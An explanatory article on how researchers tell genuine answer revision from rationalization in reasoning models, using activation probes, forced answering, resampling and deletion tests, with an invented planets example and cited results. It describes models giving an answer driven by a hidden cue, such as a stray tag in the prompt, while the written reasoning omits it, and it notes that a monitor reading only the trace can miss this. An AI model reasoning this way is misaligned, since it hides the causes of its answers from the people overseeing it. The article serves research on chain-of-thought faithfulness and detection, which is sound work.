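# When a reasoning model abandons an answer decoded early from its activations: telling real revision from rationalization

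## What an overturned early verdict is and what could explain it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Its developers train it to do this mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers and so strengthens whatever working tends to produce them. Researchers call the text before the answer the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can be long, but the person calling the model can cap its length, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) notes.

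A reasoning trace can read like someone thinking aloud, comparing options, doubting a step and going back, without the answer coming from that text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model thinks before or after it chooses an answer.

To find out, researchers examine the model's activations. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes, each of its layers computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers. These vectors are the activations, and whatever the model writes next depends on them. They may contain information about an answer before the model has written it.

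The usual tool for finding such a mark is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train separately while leaving the model itself alone. They run the model on many multiple-choice questions, save the activations from a chosen point, and label each one with the letter that the model eventually gave. The probe learns to predict the letter from the activations. In the simplest version, which *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) writes out, the probe multiplies an activation vector h by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a learned vector b:

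p = softmax(Wh + b)

For four options, the softmax function turns the resulting scores into four probabilities that add up to one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate probe that pools the activations from the whole trace so far, so it can give a new reading after every step.

Suppose a model gets the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" with the options A Earth, B Mercury, C Mars and D Jupiter. Before the model has written a word, a probe puts B at 85%. The trace opens with Mercury, which is closest to the Sun and circles it in 88 days, and then weighs the other planets. Then comes "wait": a day depends on how fast a planet spins, not on how fast it goes round the Sun, and Jupiter spins once in about ten hours. The model answers D. (The example is invented.)

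The early verdict here is B, the answer that the probe decodes from the model's activations before the trace begins or early in it. This verdict counts as overturned because the model's final answer is different.

The 85% is the probe's confidence about which answer the model will end on, which need not equal the model's own confidence in Mercury. The probe learned to forecast final answers, and on this question its forecast was wrong. If the probe is well calibrated, meaning that its 85% readings come true 85% of the time, about 150 of every 1,000 such readings will be followed by a different final answer, and these misses don't each need a special explanation. An overturned verdict becomes interesting if we treat the reading as a measurement of the model's state at that moment, because that would mean the model did favour B and then something changed.

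### Five routes from B to D

The least interesting possibility is a misreading, in which the probe reports a verdict for B that the model never held. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that just before a model writes an option's name, its activations must carry the information needed to write it. The invented trace opens with Mercury, so the probe may have picked up only the coming mention. Or the activations may hold a link between "Mercury" and "short" that plays no part in the answer. Probes test whether information is present, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) stresses that this is independent of whether the model uses it. According to *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe at the end of a trace may also recover information that the model copied from its own written explanation. A reading taken before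 the first word avoids that problem, but not the other two.

If the model did favour B, it may have genuinely revised its answer for the reason given in the trace. In that case, the model noticed that it had confused orbit with rotation, and this led it to switch to Jupiter, a better answer.

If one word of the question is changed so that it asks for the shortest year, Mercury is correct. In this version, the model favours Mercury at first, but halfway through it starts treating the question as one about days. It then writes the same "wait" and the same facts about Jupiter's spin, and ends on D. This is also a genuine revision, because the reasoning still produced the final answer, even though a mistake made that answer wrong.

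In a rationalization, something other than the stated reasoning determines the answer. Suppose the prompt contains a stray tag that marks D as correct, and the model chooses D because of the tag. It still writes about spin and orbit and never mentions the tag. This trace could match the one from the genuine revision word for word, so we can't tell the two apart by reading them.

Finally, the model may argue for Mercury to the very end and then answer D. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) includes a trace in which the model states that people learn skills through experience and that genetics determines height, both of which point to option B, and then picks D. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call this pattern non-entailment when the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They distinguish it from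 confabulation, in which the model makes up a false premise that would support its answer. An unsupported final switch is easy to spot, but its cause is hard to determine. The model could be following a hidden cue, it could have matched the planet to the wrong letter, or the switch could be chance, since models usually pick each token partly at random.

### Why a change of answer counts against the familiar form of rationalization

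Most discussion of rationalizing models concerns an answer that does not change. Cox and colleagues use "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the answer is determined before the trace begins, and they call that answer pre-committed. The definition in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) likewise refers to steps that the model constructs afterwards to justify a predetermined answer. This leads to a common working assumption, reported in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), that reasoning is more likely to be post-hoc if the model gives the same answer with and without it.

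In the planets example, a model that had committed to Mercury (B) before the first word and used the trace only to defend that choice would have answered Mercury. Cox and colleagues also give a reason to expect a model to keep its early answer. A model with limited computation gains little by rederiving an answer it is already confident in, and when its written reasoning goes wrong, it may do better to fall back on the early answer. Both habits would favor B, so the switch to D is evidence against the familiar form of rationalization, at least with B as the defended answer.

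If a model abandons an early verdict of B and answers D, anyone who suspects rationalization has to claim that something unstated fixed D. The early reading of B doesn't support that claim. People can get this backwards because researchers can often decode answers early, and models do justify answers that a hint has given them. Someone who knows both facts may come to distrust any trace that follows an early verdict.

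The claim could be true in two ways. The model may have favoured D all along while the probe misread its answer as B. This would be the familiar form, and the passage about Mercury would not describe an option the model was really considering. Alternatively, the model may have favoured B until an unstated influence changed its answer during the trace.

Rationalization can accompany a changed answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) count a response as motivated when the model picks the hinted option with the hint in the prompt and a different option without it. The answers they compare come from two separate runs, not from the start and end of one trace. Their definition suggests a kind of cause to look for in the planets case, such as a hint in the prompt, but doesn't establish whether one was present.

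Staying with B would not by itself show that the model was rationalizing either, because it might have considered the other planets seriously and come back to its first choice. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point, and therefore tracks the model's confidence throughout the trace as well as comparing the start and end.

### Genuineness depends on the cause

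Genuine revision differs from rationalization in what produced the new answer. Philosophers study a closely related problem in people. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye imagines two students, Anna and Barry, who both have excellent marks and believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her marks, while Barry believes it because he hopes so. Only Anna's belief is based on the evidence they share. Philosophers call this link between her belief and her evidence the basing relation.

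The most common analysis of that relation is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses the difficulties with this analysis, two of which apply to models with little change. One is that a belief isn't based on everything that helps cause it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not a reason for it. Similarly, a trace could push a model to D merely by repeating the word "Jupiter". A revision therefore counts as genuine only if the content of the reasoning, here the point about spin and orbit, caused the change.

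The other difficulty comes from Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, who believes his client is innocent because of a card reading and later finds a complicated but valid argument for the same conclusion. He recognizes that the argument is valid, but only the card reading is enough to make him believe the conclusion. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, but Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. Whether or not the lawyer has knowledge, a model in his position is rationalizing, because its trace contains a good argument for Jupiter but the stray tag caused it to give that answer.

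*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes rival accounts of when a belief rests on a reason. On the doxastic account, this depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer. That account suits this purpose poorly, because the main evidence of what seems good to a model is what it writes, so the trace would be used to verify itself. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the believer would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. An experimenter can test this in a model by deleting the reason and running the model again.

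None of this depends on whether D is right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They list four conditions for a trace to explain an answer faithfully: its steps make a difference to the answer, the answer depends on the stated reasons, the trace discloses the critical causes, and the reasoning is sound. They say the fourth is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that. In the planets case, the "shortest year" version has a genuine revision to a wrong answer, while the "shortest day" version with the stray tag has a right answer and a trace that is a rationalization. So if a model's answers improve after it writes "wait", that does not show that the written reasons improved them.

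### Mixed cases

The explanations can also combine. Suppose the user adds, "A friend of mine says it's Jupiter." The remark makes the model check its reasoning again, and it finds that it confused orbit with spin and changes its answer. It would have stayed with Mercury if either the remark or the discovery had been missing. A trace that leaves out the remark is incomplete, even though the reasons it gives helped change the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues treat whether a trace influences the answer and whether it discloses a cue as separate properties, either of which can occur without the other.

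Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough to produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The table still stands without the fifth leg, though that leg could have held it up alone. If the tag and the argument about spin would each have led to Jupiter, removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, and a careless investigator would conclude that the one removed had no influence.

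A third complication is that the model may work out the point about spin in its activations shortly before writing it down. Its answer then changes before the sentence that explains the change, as it would under rationalization, even though the stated reason is the real one. Barez and colleagues do not require a trace to spell out every internal computation, so by their standard this delay is harmless.

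### What each explanation predicts

The finished text can look the same in all these cases except the unsupported switch, so the investigator has to intervene in the reasoning process. Forced answering means cutting the trace off at some point and making the model answer immediately. Doing this after every sentence shows which option the model would have chosen at each point, and so when its choice changed. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) offers two useful markers. Discovery is the first sentence after which a forced answer gives a particular result, and convergence is the sentence after which the forced answer no longer changes.

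The remaining two tests each remove a possible cause. In a deletion test, the investigator cuts out the stated reasons for D and has the model continue from that point many times (called resampling), checking that it doesn't write the same reasons again. In the other test, the investigator removes the suspected outside cause, such as the tag or the friend's remark, from the prompt and runs the question again.

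| Explanation | Forced answers along the trace | When D takes over | Stated reasons for D deleted | Suspected outside cause removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | No real preference for B at the start | No change from B to D to date; D may be there from the first word | Depends on how D arose | Depends on how D arose |
| Genuine revision, better answer | B up to the decisive reason, then D | With the reason or soon after | D becomes rarer and B returns | D stays |
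| Genuine revision, worse answer | B up to the mistaken reason, then D | With the mistake or soon after | D becomes rarer and B returns | D stays |
| Rationalization of a hidden decision for D | D before the text gives a reason for it | Ahead of the stated reasons | D stays | D becomes rarer |
| Unsupported final switch | B to the end of the trace | At the answer itself | No reasons to delete | B returns if a cue caused the switch; no effect if chance did |
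| Mixed case: a cue starts a real re-examination | B up to the decisive reason, then D | With the reason or soon after | D becomes rarer | D becomes rarer, because the model seldom looks again |

The two rows for genuine revision show the same results because the tests identify causes, and the rows can be distinguished only with an answer key. The mixed case has the same first three results as genuine revision and the same last result as rationalization, so an investigator who runs only one of the two removal tests will misclassify it.

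The row for rationalization leaves open when the tag takes effect. The tag is in the prompt, so it is present from the first token. If it determined the answer D by itself, we would expect forced answers to be D from the start, and the reading of B was probably a misreading. If the model instead favoured B first and switched to D because of the tag, the tag must have taken effect only partway through the trace. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence.

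Misreading is compatible with any result in the last two columns. If the model never held B, it did not change its mind, so the tests in those columns can only show where D came from.

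## Checking that the model held the early verdict

An investigator should first check the early reading, because explaining why the model moved from B to D is of little use if it never favoured B. Researchers have four main ways to decode an early answer from the model's activations, and each measures something slightly different.

### Four readouts

The simplest is the difference-of-means probe. Cox and colleagues used it on two-way questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They ran each model on 500 training questions, saved the activation vector x at the last token before the trace, and sorted these vectors by the answer that the model eventually gave. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

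w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new question then gets a score, which is the cosine of the angle between its own activation vector and w:

s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

The score ranks questions from "no" to "yes" but is not a probability, so a threshold is needed to turn it into a verdict. Cox and colleagues judged the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question (guessing would give 0.5). Across five small models without special training in reasoning, the AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models were probably still working out the answer during the trace.

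A difference-of-means probe reads one token, but in a long trace the useful information could sit at any of thousands. An attention probe learns which tokens matter and averages over them. In outline, for activations h₁ to h_T:

a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

p = softmax(W Σ_t a_t h_t + b)

Training sets q, W and b. The vector q determines the weight a_t that each token gets, and W and b turn the weighted average into probabilities for the options. Boppana and colleagues trained this kind of probe on the opening parts of traces, cut off at random lengths, with the model's final answer as the label, so that one probe would work anywhere in a trace. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance at the same task.

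Forced answering needs no training. Boppana and colleagues cut the trace, add a prompt for a letter answer, and compare the model's own scores for A, B, C and D. But the added prompt gives the model a few more steps of computation, which it may use to form an answer it didn't already have.

Resampling shows where the reasoning tends to lead from a given point, which depends on what the model writes afterward as well as on its state at that point. It also takes a lot of compute, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If 12 of 20 continuations end on B, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so B may not be the majority answer. If 60 of 100 do, the lower end of the range is just above 50%.

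Researchers can also combine these methods. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses answers sampled after each step to find where a model settles on its answer, then trains a probe to detect that point from activations. Running the probe on new traces takes much less compute than sampling answers, but any mistakes in the sampled answers carry over to the probe.

| Readout | Training label | What a reading of B means | How it can mislead |
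|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means probe | Final answer | The activation resembles those that came before an answer of B | It may track a related concept |
| Attention probe | Final answer | Traces that began like this one usually ended on B | It may track an option that the text is about to name |
| Forced answering | None | The model says B if it has to stop here | The model may form the answer only when asked |
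| Resampling | None | Reasoning from here usually ends on B | Later reasoning can hide what the model favoured at this point |

### Every overturned verdict is a prediction error

Both kinds of probe are trained to predict the model's final answer, so every overturned verdict, like the reading of B in the planets example, is a wrong prediction. A perfect probe of this kind would never produce an overturned verdict. Suppose the activations showed both that the model favoured Mercury and that it was bound to notice its confusion about orbits. Training would reward the probe for reading D, the final answer, even though the model still favoured Mercury. To find out what the model favours at a given point in the trace, an investigator would do better to train the probe on the answers the model gives when forced to answer there.

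Good calibration does little to show that the model held the early verdict, because a probe can be equally well calibrated whether or not the model held it. If a well-calibrated probe gives its predicted answer a 90% probability in each of 1,000 traces, about 100 of them will end in a different answer. The model may have favoured the predicted answer in all 1,000 and reasoned its way out of it in 100. Or the probe may have picked up a superficial feature of the questions that goes with the final answer nine times in ten.

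Misreadings are also concentrated among the overturned verdicts. Suppose that in a hypothetical 30 of the 1,000 traces, the probe decoded the wrong early answer and the model favoured its final answer throughout. Misreadings would then make up 3% of all readings, but all 30 would fall among the 100 overturned ones, making up 30% of those. A probe that is trustworthy in general can therefore be much less so in the cases an investigator selects for study.

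### Cues, letters and related concepts

A probe will use anything in the activations that predicts its label. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that forecast the length of a trace from its first few tokens. It did well on Parity, a task in which the model must say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The model counts through the sequence digit by digit, so longer inputs produce longer traces, and the probe could have relied on input length rather than on any sign of planning. Its forecasts were poor on a task where input length didn't determine trace length.

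Answer probes can take the same kind of shortcut. If many training prompts tag one option as correct, and the model usually follows the tag, the probe may learn to detect the tag. It would then output the tagged option even in a trace where the model did not follow the tag. For the planets question, which has a stray tag on D, the investigator should use a probe trained on prompts without tags.

Option letters can also confound the reading, because models tend to discuss the options in order. Han and colleagues found this problem in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. A probe they trained on shuffled labels should have performed at chance, 33.3%, but it identified the next option 42.6% of the time. They treated the control as failed and drew no conclusion from that experiment. Cox and colleagues avoided a related problem by randomizing which answer was A and which was B,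 then labelling by meaning. On a single question, the investigator can move Mercury from B to C and take the reading again. If the reading stays on B, it reflected the letter rather than the answer.

It is harder to rule out that a probe is detecting a related concept instead of the model's answer. Cox and colleagues think their probes recovered general concepts such as plausibility or validity, rather than anything like "my answer is A". When they translated the direction for anachronisms into vocabulary, they got words like "impossible". On a task that consists entirely of spotting anachronisms, that concept is nearly the same as the answer. But on the planets question, a concept like "closest to the Sun" could be active whether or not the model was inclined to answer Mercury.

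### The option that the model is about to name

Han and colleagues ran the most thorough test of what an answer probe picks up partway through a trace. They trained two probes of the same design at the same token. One predicted M, the candidate the model would name next, and the other predicted F, its final answer. For the main analysis, they chose the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They kept only traces that ended correctly, so M and F always differed.

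The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate plays the same role, so no surface feature reveals the answer. The models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to, and any built-in thinking mode was switched off.

The two probes have different guessing levels. With K candidates, a random guess at F is right 1/K of the time. M is never the correct candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct one would be right 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract these levels, averaged over the puzzles, and call the difference the emission gap:

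Δ = (Acc(M) − mean of 1/(K − 1)) − (Acc(F) − mean of 1/K)

| Model on DecisionDepth | Next mention (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |

So the probes could nearly always identify the next candidate, but they could barely predict the final answer until the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on the final answer was 18.2% sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

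To check whether the final-answer probe was just too weak, Han and colleagues added the vector for the correct candidate to the activations at different strengths and retrained the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, its accuracy was 97.5% at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% on untouched activations. The model may still have stored its answer in another form, but any signal in this form was very faint. Shuffled labels and randomly chosen positions gave accuracies near or below chance, and the separation held in every layer they tested from layer 20 to layer 32, the last. They also tried larger probes on activations from before the reasoning began. The largest, with 6.3 million parameters, learned its training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones.

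The order reversed on Qwen3-8B. Han and colleagues ran this model with thinking switched on, gave it questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and used an attention probe over the whole trace so far. They looked at every position where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. Over 467 questions, the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 23.0 percentage points and the final-answer probe by 62.8.

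This result doesn't appear to be an artifact of the text, because the final-answer probe was already 40.2 points above its baseline at positions where the model had not yet referred to any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. The size of the difference means less than it seems to, though, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing, which makes the final answer easier to predict.

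The two settings differ in model, task, positions, type of probe and use of thinking mode, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by running two models on both tasks under one protocol, but the comparison failed because the next-mention probes didn't train properly on DecisionDepth. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their training error, and for Qwen3-8B, one run in each layer ended with a higher error than it started with. The researchers therefore didn't calculate accuracies for that task. On MMLU, the results for Qwen3.5-4B favoured the final answer by 35.6 points in one layer, but the researchers set aside a failed training check to get that figure and call it exploratory. They also warn against treating a probe's failure to train as evidence that the information is missing.

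Their interventions were no more conclusive. When they pushed the activations towards a different candidate at the point where the model gives its answer, none of 400 answers changed. They had meant this test to confirm that the method worked, so they drew no conclusion from the result. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activation vector just before one candidate's name with the vector from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

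That fits the idea that a model can mention an option without leaning towards it. But that vector has to carry the upcoming name anyway, so the change in the next mention is close to what anyone would expect. The researchers also don't claim that the swap has no effect on the final answer, because they had not decided in advance how small a change would count as none.

An investigator can apply the same idea to a single trace. In the planets example, this means checking the answer probe just before the model names Earth or Mars. If the probe still gives B there, the upcoming word can't explain the reading. If it gives B only just before "Mercury", the reading probably reflects the upcoming word.

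### Decodable is not the same as settled

Even when a probe finds real information about the answer, the model may not have settled on that answer. How early a probe can read an answer depends heavily on the task. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the final answer from the activations at each token. On Parity, the network's accuracy was still about 51%, close to chance, after the model had counted the second-to-last digit. After the last digit, accuracy rose to 97% for a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks and 94% for Qwen3-32B. On tasks like this one, the network could predict the precise answer only in the last step or two.

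On general-knowledge and common-sense questions, the answer was partly readable from the first tokens. But on almost all tasks, these early readings of Qwen3-32B were correct less often than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a coarse gist. A confident verdict that comes before the model has done any of the necessary steps is therefore suspicious on a counting problem, but much less so on a question about planets.

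A probe may also recover an answer that the model cannot yet use. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs whose output was a single digit. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could recover the right digit. They also copied the same activation vector into a second run of the model, which contained the question without the program, and tested whether the remaining layers could produce the digit. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, when both tests eventually succeeded, the second first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers after the probe, about 38% of the model's depth. These models wrote no reasoning trace, so the delay is within the processing of a single token. Still, a successful probe in a middle layer doesn't show that the model could already use the answer.

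Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looks at the same gap over the course of a trace. He used three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, from successive stages of its training, and had them add four- and six-digit numbers. He cut 231 traces after each heading, sentence or arithmetic step and demanded the sum. To say when a model had committed to the right answer, he defined

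k* = min{k : A_j = 1 for every j ≥ k}

where A_j is 1 if the forced answer at cut j is correct. In words, k* is the first cut from which every later forced answer is also correct.

The models could often give the correct sum before any reasoning. Once the reasoning started, their forced answers got much worse and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, the share of traces with a stable correct answer was between 0 and 18.8%, depending on the length of the numbers, which version wrote the trace and which version answered. At the 80% point, the share was still at most 44.4%.

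Dalton points out that a model interrupted just after finishing the tens column may give an intermediate result, so the slump in the middle doesn't mean that the models no longer held the sum. Forced answers can therefore mislead too, at least for calculations. His probes for carried digits did better than chance before the reasoning began, but steering along the direction they had found did not change the sum the way a different carry would.

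Dalton's definition requires the answer to last until the end of the trace, so it must be changed to apply to an overturned verdict. For the planets question, the test should require B to last only until the first argument against it appears in the trace.

### A working standard for a held verdict

No single readout can establish that the model held B. It is reasonable to say that it did if four conditions hold:

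1. **Independent readouts agree.** A probe and forced answering both give Mercury at the same point, and still do when the options are in a different order. Two probes trained on the same final answers hardly count as independent.
2. **The reading persists.** Mercury stays ahead over several sentences, up to the passage that challenges it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* applies a similar rule when deciding whether to stop a trace early, and waits for several identical readings in a row.
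3. **The reading survives the next-mention control.** The probe still gives Mercury when the model is about to name another planet.
4. **Most resampled continuations reach it.** When the model carries on from the same point many times, a clear majority of the traces end on Mercury.

The last condition is the strictest, and it can exclude verdicts that the model did hold. Suppose the model initially favours Mercury but corrects the confusion about orbits nine times out of ten. Most continuations will then end on Jupiter, even though forced answers at the start give Mercury every time. Discarding every such case would lose the revisions that the model makes most reliably. It is better to group these cases separately and say only that the model would have answered Mercury if stopped, but was not on course to end there.

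If the other conditions also fail, the early verdict is unconfirmed. Calling it a misreading requires positive evidence, such as forced answers that are D from the first sentence onward, or a decoded answer that stays B when Mercury moves to option C.

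## Following the answer from the early verdict to the conclusion

If an early verdict passes these checks, the investigator next looks for the point in the trace where the model abandoned it. To find it, the investigator measures the probability of each option after every step, using the probe or a forced answer, and plots the results as curves. Boppana and colleagues count each paragraph as a step, while most other groups use sentences.

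Under greedy decoding, a model always picks its most likely next token, so continuing from any point in its own trace reproduces the rest of that trace. The model will seem to have settled on its final answer from the first word, even if it settled later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* and call such continuations tautological. They instead compare the probabilities the model gives to each possible verdict at each point, which can differ from step to step.

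### Finding the change point

Here are some invented forced answers for the planets question. Earth and Mars share whatever B and D leave over.

| Step | What the trace has just added | B (Mercury) | D (Jupiter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 70% | 12% |
| 1 | Mercury is closest to the Sun | 80% | 8% |
| 2 | It circles the Sun in 88 days | 84% | 6% |
| 3 | Earth needs a whole year | 78% | 9% |
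| 4 | Jupiter is by far the largest | 40% | 46% |
| 5 | But Jupiter needs almost twelve years | 75% | 13% |
| 6 | So Mercury looks right | 82% | 8% |
| 7 | Wait, a day depends on spin | 45% | 38% |
| 8 | Mercury takes 59 days to spin once | 12% | 52% |
| 9 | Jupiter spins once in about ten hours | 3% | 93% |
| 10 | The answer is D | 1% | 98% |

D takes the lead at step 4 and immediately loses it. Few people would call that a change of mind, so a definition of the change point has to account for such brief leads.

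Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, use the last switch, the step from which the same option stays in the lead. This is Dalton's rule with the leading option in place of the correct answer, and it gives step 8 in the table. Zhang and colleagues add a margin. For a yes-or-no question they compute the log-odds,

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and look for the first point at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2, a probability of about 88%, and after which it never loses the lead before the answer appears in the text. Applied to B and D, this gives step 9, because the log-odds at step 8 are only about 1.5. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* picks the largest single rise in the model's confidence, which is also at step 9. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) takes a statistical route and fits Bayesian change-point models, which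 test whether a series changes abruptly and estimate when.

These rules date the arrival of the final answer, but none requires that a different answer came before it, which matters just as much for identifying an overturned verdict. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, count a reversal only if one answer leads for at least three consecutive readings, another later leads for at least three, and the second is the final answer. The planets trace just meets this test, since B leads from step 0 to step 3 and D leads from step 8 to step 10, the minimum three readings.

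This persistence rule filters out the blip at step 4, but it would also miss a real change near the end. If the trace had stopped at step 9, the same revision would not have counted. The rule can never detect an unsupported final switch, because that switch happens at the answer itself. It therefore makes sense to require three readings in a row for B, date the change by the last switch, and list changes in the last two steps separately. The investigator should also set the rule before looking at the traces, because three steps could mean three sentences or three paragraphs.

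All these rules require the finished trace. Confidence partway through can't replace it, because the leading answer may still change. Okcu and colleagues found this when gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, chose moves in a grid. Even when the move it would eventually make already had a probability above 90%, there was an 8.9% chance that a different move would become the most probable before the end.

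Researchers disagree about whether answers usually change in one jump. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest when gpt-oss-20b solved maths problems. In Okcu and colleagues' grid task, the same model switched its preferred move 6.0 times on average before settling, and they describe the process as gradual. The tasks are different, but the selection of traces probably matters too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* excludes traces in which the model was right without reasoning or in which reasoning raised the probability of the right answer by less than 0.5. The remaining traces are the ones most likely to contain a large rise, and in none of them did the model start with the right answer and reason to a wrong one. An investigator who doesn't know whether D is an improvement on B shouldn't expect a single jump.

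### Comparing the curve with the text

The text may or may not announce a revision, and the decoded answer may or may not move. This gives four combinations.

| | Decoded answer moves | Decoded answer stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Text revises** | Possible genuine revision, though a rationalization can look the same | Rechecking, or doubt that has no effect on the answer |
| **Text does not revise** | Silent change: an unsupported switch, a hidden cause, or reasoning that the model never wrote down | Steady progress towards an answer held from early on |

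Cases where the model overturned its early verdict go in the middle column. If the early readout was wrong, the case goes in the right column, because the model favoured D all along and only the readout changed.

Many traces fall in the top right cell. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, collected over 9,000 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of questions. In 84% to 89% of the traces, depending on the model, the model proposed only one answer, but it did so about five to nine times on average. A word like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" immediately followed at least half of the proposals that weren't the last. Most second thoughts in these traces led back to the same answer. These figures count answers in the text, so they would miss cases where a model leaned towards another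 option without proposing it.

Boppana and colleagues compared text and activations in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a checked version of the MMLU exam, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Besides their attention probe and forced answering, they used a third readout, a monitor that saw only the text. The monitor, another language model called Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the trace so far and named the answer the reasoning model seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if the text didn't yet show a preference. They instructed it not to solve the question itself and not to treat discussion of an option as support for it.

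On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering could often identify the final answer at the very start, long before the monitor could. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in its text although it is already confident, and say they aren't accusing models of deception. To measure this, they fitted a smooth curve to each readout's average accuracy, took the slopes at every 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences between the readouts' slopes. A value near zero means that both readouts' accuracy rose at about the same rate as the text went on.

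| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but less than twofold for GPT-OSS. The measure compares slopes, so it would be zero if the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor throughout, even though the text would leave out much of what the probe could decode. It also averages over questions, so it can't classify an individual trace.

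### Do inflection points mark changes of answer?

The monitor also labelled inflection points as backtracks, realizations or reconsiderations. If models wrote these for show, they should be just as common in traces where the model was confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability from start to finish. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the 215 that met this condition contained 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 per step in its 124 highly confident traces and 0.096 in the other 390.

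According to the paper's abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts". That is a much stronger claim than a rate that roughly doubles, and it uses a different criterion. A trace can miss the 90% mark even if the early verdict never changes. The probe may stay at 80% on one answer throughout, which is no shift, or climb from 60% to 95% without the leading option changing.

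Counting inflection points rather than comparing rates narrows the gap somewhat. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that traces in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout contained about 28% of all steps and about 15% of all inflection points. For GPT-OSS, the same arithmetic puts about 10% of inflection points in such traces. The safer conclusion is that doubt in the text is more common when the probe's confidence is lower. Harder questions would produce that pattern by lowering the probe's confidence and making the text more hesitant, even if no "wait" coincided with a change of answer.

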